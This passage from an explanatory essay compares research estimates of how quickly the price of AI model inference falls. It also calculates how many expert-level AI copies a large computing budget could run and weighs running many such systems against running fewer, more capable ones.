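Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues studied this in *The Price of Progress* (2025), using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the price of each model's tokens by the number it used on a test, so a model that reasoned at length counted as more expensive. Among the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Across all models it fell more slowly, by a factor of almost two.

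The studies disagree by enough to change the answer from one year to nine:

| What the estimate measures | Annual fall in price | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on a science test (Gundlach and colleagues) | 31-fold | 1.3 years |
| Cheapest way to complete a task (Epoch AI) | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score (Gundlach and colleagues; Epoch AI) | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
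| Better algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Lowest scores on the science test (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.7-fold | 8.7 years |
| Tokens of constant quality across the market (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

Epoch AI published the 13-fold figure in September 2026. The last row comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which tracks the list prices of hundreds of models between January 2025 and July 2026 and adjusts them for ability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, but it did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu's index covers models of every quality, while the estimates that show faster declines track the cheapest model at each level of ability. Those estimates are more relevant here because someone who wants a particular job done can choose the cheapest model that can do it.

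Zhu's method also leaves out any saving from using fewer tokens. The paper tries to measure the price per completed task too, but its data are consistent with either a rise or a fall. The first version included a result on this question, which Zhu later withdrew. The token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate, so they cannot test that estimate.

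Even accurate price figures would not show how many copies a fixed number of chips can run, because prices also fall when chips become cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, and neither lets an existing chip do more work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone reduce the price about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed fleet of chips would need a little over four years to make up a hundredfold disadvantage. If its fleet also grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently did, the combined gain would be twelvefold a year, and the developer would need less than two years. By then, the 72,000 workers in the example would have become about 7 million.

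These rates may not continue. Epoch AI warns that there is probably a size below which a model cannot act as a capable general agent, however well its developers train it. Small models that imitate large ones also seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar work, and they do particularly well on the kind of test these studies use. Even if the price of answering exam questions falls tenfold a year, the price of having AI run a department might fall much more slowly.

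Ord argues that the costs might also persist because reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs. In his view, it would take about 10,000 times more of this training to match the benefit of 100 times more inference, so developers would find it hard to replace long reasoning with better training. Epoch AI considers the evidence thin because it comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and one chart had no numbers on its horizontal axis. In another study, models trained with a newer method improved twice as fast with added computation as models trained with an older one.

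### Scarce systems that are better than experts

The price of a given level of ability can fall while the best systems become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on the science test coincided with higher spending. Human-level work could therefore become cheap while the strongest systems are still too expensive to run in large numbers.

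Suppose the first system to match a top expert costs $1,000 an hour to run, ten times as much as an expert who charges $100. OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026, roughly $50 billion, comes to $5.7 million an hour. If the company spent all of it on this system, it could run 5,700 copies at once. Working day and night, they would do as much as about 24,000 experts working 40 hours a week. That is as many people as a large research institution employs, but far fewer than the millions of workers in most of the earlier counts.

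If the cost then fell tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for the equivalent of 2.4 million experts after two years. The company could instead keep the number at 24,000 and use 100 times as much computation on each problem. By Ord's rule, this would improve the system about as much as training it with 25 times the computation, if the gains had not levelled off. The company could then choose between running millions of systems as good as an expert and running far fewer that were considerably better than any expert.

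Whether many systems or one more capable system is more valuable depends on the work. A company with a million routine programming tasks would want many adequate programmers, while an unsolved problem in physics might need one system better than any physicist. Kidd thought expensive inference made the first generation of AI systems less likely to be dangerous because of their speed or numbers, and became slightly more concerned about systems that are qualitatively more intelligent than people.
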